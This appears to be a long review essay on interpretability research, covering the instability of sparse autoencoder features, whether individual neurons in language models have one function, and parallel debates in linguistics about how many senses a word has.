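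The percentage of features that recur depends heavily on the SAE. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of features between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, but those SAEs had smaller dictionaries and used the older sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose's main results are for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Just over half of the features appeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth appeared in at most 5%. With the older penalty, fewer than 1% of features were this unstable, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

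Rare features are the least consistent across SAEs trained with different random seeds. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues against pessimism about this consistency and reports an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. The average was 0.96 for the most frequent features and 0.51 for the rarest. Different training runs may therefore find similar common features, but a safety check would also have to cover rare ones.

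Recurring across training runs doesn't make a feature a distinct concept, either. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict from a single run which features would recur. The best predictor was how crowded a feature's surroundings were. Features with many close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

### A missing list or a faulty method?

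SAEs split features, leave gaps in them, and differ in which ones they find. Researchers have reproduced all three problems with artificial data whose true features they chose themselves. The problems can therefore occur even when there is a natural list of features, so they don't show that networks lack one.

Chanin and colleagues generated data from four features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with another, as *lion* can occur only with an initial L, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

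SAEs from different training runs can disagree because they have more features than the data. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data that had 80. Each SAE matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with extra features can represent one true feature by any of several similar directions, and which direction it learns can vary between runs.

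True features can also lie too close together for an SAE to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 features, of which 20 lay in a single plane and the others pointed in all directions. The 80 scattered features recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs tended to find the plane itself. The researchers saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one run occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another. They don't claim that closeness explains every unstable feature, but their results suggest that some of what SAEs reliably recover is structure larger than a single feature. Barez and colleagues similarly say that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent across seeds than individual features.

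Some of the instability has a more mundane cause. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activations are so large that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. SAEs can reconstruct that direction from many different sets of features, so the set differs from run to run. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The researchers then removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that two runs had in common rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Because one change to the procedure raised agreement so much, it is risky to infer much about a model from a low rate of agreement.

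There is also some evidence that SAEs respond to real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The explanations of the features still scored highly, but a much smaller proportion of the features recurred across seeds than in the trained model. The recurrence in the trained model must therefore come largely from what the model has learned.

None of this shows that a complete list exists. Song and colleagues adapt a proof that, under certain conditions, two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. One condition is that the data are exact sums of a few directions from a fixed set, which is close to assuming that such a list exists.

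Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on data that meet this condition and on data that might not. They changed the TopK SAE in three ways: they let activations be negative, discouraged features that tend to be active together from having similar directions, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. They measured agreement between two runs as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, the changes raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, agreement with the same changes was 0.375, slightly below the ordinary SAE's 0.398. Allowing negative activations alone worked best there, at 0.631.

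Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to optimisation, meaning that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few items from a fixed list. Neither their results nor the other experiments with SAEs distinguish between these explanations. Splitting, absorption and instability are serious objections to treating an SAE's output as the natural list, but only weak evidence that no such list exists.

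### Several grains in one dictionary

If the training objective is at fault, changing it should help. Bart Bussmann, a joint first author of the paper on canonical units, also worked on the best-known attempt to do this. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE that contains smaller SAEs, like a set of Russian dolls. Their version for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 features in a fixed order. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. Leaving aside a term that prevents dead features, the loss adds up the errors at all these sizes:

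$$\text{Loss}=\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. Suppose "starts with L" is among the first 2,048 features and *lion* comes later. The smallest SAE has to reconstruct *lion* without a *lion* feature, so it does better if "starts with L" stays active. The *lion* feature can then add what is missing, and switching the general feature off gains much less.

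Bussmann and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features rather than the number on each token. With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one feature per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

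Bussmann and colleagues found the same effect in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature SAE had a feature for female words, including *she*, *girl* and the names *Lily* and *Sue*. In a 1,000-feature SAE, this feature no longer fired on *Lily*, which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for *Lily* and *Sue* and kept the general one intact. They conclude that the problems of large SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limitations.

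Their evidence on absorption is convincing. A dictionary that covers several levels of detail at once also removes part of the puzzle about dogs and greyhounds, since it can have a feature for each and neither has to be the only correct one. It would also satisfy a researcher whose list contains both dogs and breeds.

The design still doesn't reveal which levels the model uses. The researchers chose the five sizes, and a feature's place in the order depends on how much it helps with reconstruction. Hierarchy doesn't guarantee agreement between runs either, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Song and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE and found that TopK and BatchTopK were more consistent across seeds than a Matryoshka version. Gerasimov and colleagues had better results with a related design, which trains one dictionary to work with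 several numbers of active features. This cut the share of unstable features from about 10% to 3%, again with slightly worse reconstruction.

It is also hard to tell whether one feature belongs under another. A common test is whether the specific feature fires only when the general one does. In *Tree SAE*, Cao (2026) shows that this test produces false positives, pairing features with unrelated meanings. Cao adds a condition on how the two features contribute to reconstruction and reports that the resulting SAE learns hierarchical pairs much better. Firing patterns alone are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary's features form a taxonomy.

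Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. When they used single features to predict known properties of text, such as its language or sentiment, the effect of dictionary size varied across datasets, and no size was best for all of them. A researcher sorting documents by topic may want one feature for mathematics, while one studying how a model solves equations may need separate features for algebra and geometry. Choosing a dictionary size only roughly controls how finely the features divide concepts, and it doesn't fix absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found at every size they tested. A researcher who wants to catch every instance of deception, for example, would still have to check the chosen feature against labelled examples of deception.

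## The case for counting concepts by what a unit does

Checking a feature against labelled examples of deception shows when it fires, but not how the model uses it. A feature might fire on every deceptive passage and have no effect on the model's answer, or it might have the same effect in deceptive passages as in many harmless ones. Some researchers therefore look for a unit's meaning in its effects. On their view, a unit has one meaning if it has one function in the network, even if the inputs that activate it look unrelated to a human reader.

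### Evidence, convenience and definition

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out this position in detail. It starts from the five criteria that researchers already use, which are easiest to tell apart by looking at particular studies.

Some researchers judge a unit by whether its inputs belong together. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use one such score in *MonoLoss*. It normally requires comparing every pair of items in a dataset, but they compute it in a single pass, which makes it fast enough to use in training SAEs. Others ask whether a unit reliably detects a concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, score how well a unit's activations separate one concept from others. The automated scores that Zhang and Wang criticise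 test whether a unit can be described briefly, while Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron includes a causal test. Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to test whether features split into smaller parts.

A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. The feature for "starts with L" that doesn't fire on *lion* has coherent inputs and a short description, but it isn't a reliable detector. A variable that counts repetitions of a step does a single job but would fail a test based on its inputs.

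The paper deals with these conflicts by giving the criteria different roles. Some are evidence that a unit is monosemantic but don't prove it, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. Coherent inputs seem to be this kind of criterion, since a unit with one job will often but not always respond to one kind of thing. Other criteria describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. A short description is the obvious candidate, because whether one exists depends partly on which words people happen to have.

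The paper defines monosemanticity by only two criteria. The unit must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model, and splitting the unit must not give a better explanation at the chosen level of detail.

A causally relevant variable is something the model tracks that affects what it does. One example is whether a subject is singular or plural, which the model needs to choose between *is* and *are*. In a study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control this choice. Any one of those neurons could meet the causal condition even though dozens of others carry the same information. Zhang and Wang would call such neurons redundant, but redundancy is a different fault from having several meanings.

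The unit that fires on all dogs makes the condition about splitting easier to see. Suppose a researcher wants to explain why a model expects *bark* after "the dog began to". If every breed has the same effect on the next word, dividing the unit into poodles, greyhounds and beagles adds nothing to the explanation, so the unit meets the condition. If the researcher instead wants to explain why the model recommends a greyhound for racing, dividing the unit improves the explanation, so the same unit fails the condition. The researcher chooses what to explain, but whether the unit meets the condition then depends on the model, and the researcher can be wrong about it.

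Zhang and Wang also say that a unit is atomic relative to an explanation. In their method, however, the researcher starts with a list of concepts and checks the units against it, whereas here the researcher chooses only the level of detail and must find out by experiment which variables the model uses. This also somewhat weakens the sceptics' argument, because if a model has one good explanation in terms of dogs and another in terms of breeds, neither has to be the natural list of concepts.

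High scores on tests of a unit's inputs count for less on this account. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines monosemanticity as reliable activation on one semantic pattern. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE, it reports a correlation of 0.71 between units' stability and their monosemanticity in this sense. That may help researchers find promising units, but it doesn't show that those units do one job. Training an SAE to raise such a score adds the risk that the score will rise without any improvement in what it is supposed to be evidence of.

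### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Two studies from November 2026 looked at the functions of individual neurons rather than SAE features. A neuron's connections are already part of the model, so researchers can follow them without training a second network.

The neurons in these studies belong to a language model's MLP layers. Such a layer reads from the residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network, and adds its own output to it. In many recent models each neuron has two reading directions, *g* (the gate) and *u*, and one writing direction, *d*:

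$$a(x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

$$\text{Added to the residual stream:}\quad a(x)\,d$$

Here *x* is the layer's input vector and *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the gate is open when *g*·*x* is positive. The layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add. This sum has the same form as the one in an SAE's decoder, except that the model itself learned these directions.

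A neuron can therefore respond to many kinds of input and still have very few kinds of effect. A positive activation pushes the residual stream along *d*, and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. The context determines the size and sign of the activation, but it can't change *d*.

For many neurons, counting concepts by inputs or by outputs should give similar answers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the two in 12 language models and finds that a large proportion of neurons in every model manipulate the same concept they detect. "Enrichment" neurons, which add more of the direction they detect, dominate in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards "depletion" neurons, which remove it. The choice between inputs and outputs matters most for neurons whose output affects a different concept from the one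 they detect.

### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) from the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They accept that the label "monosemantic" can depend on what someone chooses to count as one concept, and add that responses that look unrelated may turn out to have something in common once researchers understand the computation behind them. So they set out to classify each neuron by its computational functions, and treated the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

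One method starts with the occasions on which a neuron fires. For each one, it traces which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output. This pattern of causes and effects is called a subcircuit. The method then clusters the subcircuits, and each cluster is a mode. A neuron with one mode may fire on varied texts, but its causes and effects follow one pattern.

To see how this could apply to word senses, imagine a neuron that fires on *chicken* both in text about farmyards and in menus. If the same earlier neurons drive it in both contexts, and the same later neurons use its output, it has one mode. If farm-related neurons drive it in one context and cooking-related neurons in the other, and its output feeds different computations, it has two modes. Researchers can count the modes without first deciding whether the bird and the meat are one concept.

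Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the rest. The others have a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. People could argue about whether the two uses are related, since Colorado has tornadoes and both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "ado". Comparing subcircuits can separate the uses without settling that argument.

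Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions that a short description can capture. They also say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

How much a firing matters depends on its strength. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence on later computation when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

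The researchers also used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced its strong activations with values a model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

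The 95% figure is probably the least informative of these results, because random text is easy to rule out. "Colorado" might score very well on this measure even if the neuron also fired on Utah. The simulation is better evidence, since it has to get the strength of each activation roughly right and is scored using the model's own predictions. Still, both experiments test descriptions, and an accurate description of a unit with two functions can list both. The number of modes is better evidence of whether a neuron meets the definition in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*.

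### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons' function more directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, their work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They concentrated on what a neuron contributes to the model's output, and therefore on its writing direction.

To translate that direction into words they used the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed this technique to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The calculation is simple in outline, as Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains. A researcher nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the final layer moves in response. Averaging this response over many positions and prompts gives a matrix *J*, which describes that layer's typical influence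 on the output. Multiplying by a further matrix *U*, which converts the final layer's vector into a score for every token, gives a reading of the neuron's direction:

$$\text{token scores}=U\,J\,d$$

The neuron would add one concept if the top tokens were *cat*, *kitten* and *paw*, but two unrelated concepts if they were *cat*, *kitten*, *car* and *wheel*.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Looking at a single direction did not guarantee this result, because a neuron's writing direction could have been a sum of several meanings, like the word vector for *tie*.

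However, the figure measures only what a neuron adds "at once", on a given occasion. It doesn't measure how many different situations lead the neuron to add it, which is what earlier researchers usually meant by calling a neuron polysemantic. The J-lens can also miss an unusual effect that a neuron has in a particular sentence, because *J* is an average. And a list of tokens is much better suited to describing a neuron that promotes a name than one that counts repetitions.

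Shone and Dunlap supplemented the readings by switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts therefore seem to be spread across many neurons but still readable. This limits what to expect from a single neuron, which may contribute only a small part of what produces an answer.

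The companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether these neurons are useful. Neurons selected by both their inputs and their outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training. These uneven results make sense if a neuron is mainly defined by what it adds, because steering uses that contribution directly, whereas detection depends on the neuron firing whenever the text is harmful and at no other time.

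### One neuron, two Johns

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how much depends on the criterion for counting concepts. Shone and Dunlap describe its behaviour on two prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both, the neuron adds *John*. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds *John* by pushing against its writing direction. An automated description of when the neuron activates, of the kind that much past work relied on, doesn't mention John.

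The five criteria give this neuron different results:

| Criterion | Verdict on the neuron |
|---|---|
| Its inputs belong together | Fails if researchers group the prompts by subject, passes if they group them by the answer |
| It reliably detects one concept | Two prompts are too few to tell |
| A short description covers it | "Adds *John*" covers both prompts, but the automated description missed it |
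| It does one causal job | Passes on these prompts, judging by its output |
| Splitting it wouldn't help | Depends on what the researcher wants to explain |

The result in the last row depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If the question is why the model answered *John* rather than *Peter*, one unit that adds *John* is a good answer, and dividing it into a unit for software and a unit for scripture would be pointless. But if the question is how the model retrieves the program's name, it matters that something related to password cracking activated the neuron on this occasion. Treating the software cases separately would improve that explanation, so at this grain the neuron fails.

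The methods in the two neuron studies could also give different results in this case. Shone and Dunlap's method uses the neuron's contribution, which is the same on both prompts. The subcircuits that Tigges and colleagues cluster include the earlier neurons that drove the firing, and these are likely to differ between a question about software and a question about the Bible. Their method might therefore find two modes in a neuron with one output. Both methods count by function, but it isn't obvious how much weight to give the causes of a neuron's firing and how much to give its effects.

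Someone who is sure that the neuron has one meaning still has to say what that meaning is. It could be the name John or just the sequence of letters. If it is the letters, the neuron would be an output-side counterpart to the neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa suggest respond to a shared word form. An SAE for the base version of the same model has a feature at a different grain, which Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, automatically labels as prominent individuals named John, particularly in religious or historical contexts. If that label is accurate, the feature covers the evangelist and probably not the password cracker. A researcher studying what the model has learned about early Christianity would want the SAE feature, while one studying how it retrieves names might prefer the neuron.

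### One model, strong firings and ordinary text

Much of the criticism of this work concerns how far its results extend. Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It reports how many of each model's strongest activations had to be kept on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

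Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number they needed went up in all four families of dense models, meaning those without separate experts:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
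| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers make Olah's plan of checking components one at a time look much more laborious, though they don't show that any neuron has more than one job. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features on an average token, but they covered one layer rather than a whole model and weren't held to the same limit on loss. However, researchers rarely need to account for everything a model does on a token. Arora and colleagues found about a hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement, which shows that the circuit for one behaviour can be small even if many components are active across the model.

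The Goodfire figure also leaves out some neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues didn't remove any of its activations. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12% at the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. They haven't yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

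If the router is responsible, that undermines the claim that neurons are naturally monosemantic, but it is less of a problem for counting concepts by function. A neuron that receives only one sort of token has a narrower function in that model, whether the narrowness comes from the neuron itself or from the router.

Weak activations are a more serious difficulty. A 2.9% rise in average loss is small, but an average reveals little about rare cases, which are the concern of the safety argument for monosemantic units. If only strong activations were counted, a neuron that fires strongly on Colorado and weakly on a hundred other subjects would appear to have one job. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in another Qwen model have one main job, but notes that the share changes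 with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing".

Tigges and colleagues can reply that they measured importance rather than assuming it. If removing an activation makes almost no difference to the model, ignoring it is somewhat justified under a theory that defines meaning by function. This reply is fair for any single weak activation but less convincing for all of them together. Many small contributions can add up, and a contribution that makes no difference on most text could still matter on some.

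In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this research was originally meant to anticipate surprising behaviour, so the real test is text unlike what researchers normally use. Suggested texts include patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). An explanation should also tell researchers more about what the model will do than they could learn from reading the prompt. If a neuron has a second function only during a jailbreak, researchers who cluster its firings on ordinary text will find only one mode.

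Counting a unit's jobs from data misses any jobs that don't come up in the data. Researchers could instead read its possible jobs from its connections, without running any text, but that count risks including jobs the unit never does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses strong connections between components that never interact on real data. Such a connection looks like part of the unit's job but may be useless or even harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

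Turner and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, hold the older view that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, in ways that vary with context. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of the evidence. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. VPD, a method that breaks a network's weights into parts, also yields fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which would be surprising if those layers had more features than neurons.

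If Linsefors is right, a neuron could have a single job even though the stream it reads from contains many overlapping directions. This is still a prediction about typical, well-trained models, supported mainly by theory and work with toy models. Even if it holds, a neuron might not represent only one concept. Bricken and colleagues described a one-neuron language model that, even without superposition, performed better when its neuron responded to two kinds of context instead of one.

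### Is a causal role a concept?

Someone could accept all of these results and still deny that they are about concepts. "Raises the probability of *John*" describes an effect on the output, which isn't obviously something the model represents in the way a map represents a city.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) provides useful terms for this objection. It distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the part of the system that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. A neuron or a direction is a vehicle, and the Golden Gate Bridge is a possible content. We can find that a vehicle has one causal role without knowing what its content is. Philosophers disagree about what makes something represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. One source of disagreement, which also arises for the John neuron, is whether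 content depends on the inputs that cause a representation or on the behaviour it leads to.

Proponents reply that a causal role often tells researchers what they need to know. Someone who insisted on a recognisable category of inputs would get the wrong answer about the features that track singular and plural nouns, or about the repetition counter. Roles also support intervention. If a researcher has correctly identified a unit that carries "the subject is plural", changing that unit should change the verb.

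This reply works best where the effect is specific and easy to observe, and it is harder to apply to deception. A unit that makes a model leave out an unwelcome fact has one effect, but that effect might contribute to a lie in one conversation and to tact in another. If the network treats the two alike, the unit maps onto a single variable and passes the causal test. Whether it passes the other test depends on what the researcher wants to explain. To explain the difference between lying and tact, the researcher may need to look at how this unit combines with others, because dividing the unit won't reveal a distinction that the network doesn't make there.

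Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, so they would expect the answer to change with the purpose. They compare a network to a living thing, which biologists can study as organs, cells or molecules without calling one level the real one. A mechanism at one level contains smaller mechanisms, so on this view feature splitting needn't mean that SAEs have failed to find the right parts. Researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention.

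Experiments alone still can't settle how similar two firings must be to count as the same use. No two firings have exactly the same causes and effects, so Tigges and colleagues need some standard for putting two subcircuits in one cluster. With a strict standard, a neuron for dogs might have a mode for each breed, and with a loose one, the farmyard and menu uses of *chicken* might share a mode. A researcher can test whether a finer division predicts the model's behaviour better, and stop dividing when it doesn't. But a very fine division will often predict slightly better than a coarse one, just as a longer dictionary entry will often fit a few more sentences, so someone still has to decide how much improvement justifies counting another meaning.

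## Can the senses of a word be counted?

Dictionary editors have to decide how many senses to list for each word, and their decisions often differ. *Rock* and *crystal* can each mean a material or a single piece of it. According to *Toward an Integrative Approach for Making Sense Distinctions* (2022), Merriam-Webster, Oxford and Wiktionary separate these meanings for *rock* but not for *crystal*. Some editors are "splitters", who prefer many narrow senses, and others are "lumpers", who prefer a few broad ones.

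Researchers who want one unit per concept need a list of concepts (the set C in Zhang and Wang's framework), and word senses are an obvious place to start. Part of C would be ready to use if linguists could say how many senses words such as *chicken* and *over* have. Otherwise, sceptics can cite word senses as an example of a list that seems natural but is hard to write down.

### Tests for separate senses

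Linguists have devised tests that depend less on an editor's taste. One is to use a word once in a sentence that calls for two of its possible meanings. *Expire* can mean "die" or "cease to be valid", and "Arthur and his driving license expired yesterday" sounds like a joke because the verb has to mean both at once. Linguists call this effect zeugma and take it as a sign that the word has two senses. But a man can call Ann and Beth his aunts without sounding odd, even if they come from different sides of his family, as one would expect if *aunt* has a single general sense.

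Another test uses a pronoun. "John read a line from his new poem. It was straight." sounds wrong because *it* would have to refer to a drawn line, while the first sentence was about a line of verse. Falkum and Vicente, who give the examples of *expire* and *line*, add that these tests don't distinguish polysemy from homonymy. The tests show at most that a word is ambiguous, not whether its meanings are related.

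The results can also change with the wording. In 1981 the linguist Neal Norrick compared two sentences about a dissertation. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" is odd, apparently because the ideas provoke thought and the paper turns yellow. "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking though yellowed with age" is natural. *Still* and *though* add a contrast that someone might want to draw, but they don't change what a dissertation is. If zeugma shows that a word has two senses, *dissertation* has two senses in the first sentence and one in the second.

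Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, repeat a similar example about *paint*. It is odd to say that one person is painting and another is too if one is working on a portrait and the other on road markings, but not if the speaker is talking about how both try to get the colour on evenly. Trott and Bergen also mention a doubt about the method, that a sentence may sound odd because it is hard to see why anyone would say it rather than because a word in it is ambiguous.

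Such cases led the linguist Geeraerts (1993), in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries*, to conclude that the line between two senses and one general sense is itself unstable. Geeraerts sorted the tests into three kinds and found that they can contradict one another. Geeraerts, in *Sense individuation*, a later chapter, illustrates them with *port*:

- The logical test is whether the word can be both true and false of the same thing. A bottle of Sandeman is a port, but it isn't a port with ships in it.
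- The linguistic test is the kind described above. "At midnight the ship passed the port, and so did the bartender" works only as a pun if the bartender was handing someone a drink.
- The definitional test is whether one definition can cover every use and still distinguish the word from others. "Sweet fortified wine from Portugal" covers both vintage and blended port, but only something as empty as "thing" covers the wine and the harbour.

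All three tests give two senses for *port*, which is a homonym. They give different counts for *dog*, which can mean any member of the species or only a male one. The logical test gives two senses, because "Lady is a dog, but not a dog" can be true if Lady is a female dog. The definitional test gives one, because a definition of the species already covers the males.

For some words no number seems right. Geeraerts reports a series of sentences by the linguist Alan Cruse in which John likes blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, cars and elegant clothes, and so on through aftershave and vintage port to marshmallows. None of these pairs sounds odd, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" does. By the zeugma test *like* must have at least two senses, yet the series has no point where one sense stops and the next begins. Cruse concluded that it is meaningless to ask how many senses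 *like* has.

### One *keep* or several?

People can agree about what every sentence means and still disagree about how many senses a word has. English speakers say *keep the money*, *keep the car in the garage* and *keep the crowd happy*. The linguist Ray Jackendoff argues that *keep* must be polysemous, because these phrases are about possession, location and a state of mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replies that *keep* expresses the same concept, KEEP, every time and that the apparent differences come from the words around it.

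The two views are closer than they sound. As Falkum and Vicente explain, Jackendoff gives all the senses a common form, roughly "cause a state of X to last over time", where X comes from a different field for each sense. The views differ on whether the verb's meaning or its context determines the field. It is hard to think of a sentence that would settle this, since both accounts can give each sentence the same meaning.

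Charles Ruhl had already defended a view like Fodor's for words in general. Ruhl held that most words with many dictionary senses have one abstract meaning, and that the variation comes from context. A hearer has to look at the rest of the sentence to decide which sense of *keep* applies, so linguists who share Ruhl's view argue that a list of senses adds nothing to what the hearer learns from the sentence.

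This explains how hearers might manage without a list, but it doesn't show that there is only one meaning. *Chocolate*, for example, can mean a solid food or a hot drink. In "a cup of chocolate", the words *a cup of* indicate a liquid, so a hearer could work out that the phrase refers to the drink without having stored that sense. Geeraerts points out that the drink is still a different reading, and a well-established one. People wonder whether speakers store both readings or derive one from the other only because they recognise two.

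A language model could represent *keep* as Fodor describes it, with one feature for the verb and others for the things being kept. The verb's feature would have a single function, but a researcher might not learn much from a label broad enough to cover keeping money, cars and crowds.

### What speakers might store

Much of the research on polysemy is about what speakers store in memory for a word like *school*, which can refer to a building that needs a new roof, an institution that announces budget cuts or the place where someone made friends.

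The simplest account, which linguists call sense enumeration, is that speakers store a list of senses for each word and choose from it. Once a hearer has chosen a sense for each word, the meanings can combine in the ordinary way. But the lists may be very long, as Brugman's nearly one hundred uses of *over* suggest, and the choices affect one another. Five words with four senses each have 1,024 possible combinations. Linguists may also mistake something the context contributes for part of the word's meaning, which Falkum and Vicente call the "polysemy fallacy".

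Other accounts give a polysemous word a single representation, such as a thin core containing only what its senses have in common. This works fairly well for some verbs. In Alexandra Spalek's analysis of the Spanish verbs *cortar* ("cut") and *romper* ("break"), both describe something connected becoming disconnected, and *cortar* adds that the process is controlled. Nouns are harder. Some psychologists have suggested that the core of *rabbit* might include being animate, being edible and being meat. Foraker and Murphy object that a rabbit running across a field isn't meat, and a rabbit in a stew isn't animate. Supporters could reply that the core is a cluster of properties, most of which apply in most uses.

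The single representation could instead be rich. In James Pustejovsky's generative lexicon, the entry for a noun includes what kind of thing it names, what the thing is made of, what it is for and how it came to exist. Context determines which part is relevant. People walk through the opening of a door but paint the panel, and both belong to the entry for *door*. The building, the staff and the place where children spend their days could all belong to one entry for *school*, so that mentioning one makes the others easier to think of.

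Robyn Carston has proposed that when speakers use a word, they may first retrieve only a pointer to a range of concepts, rather than a concept itself, along with some limits on what the word can express.

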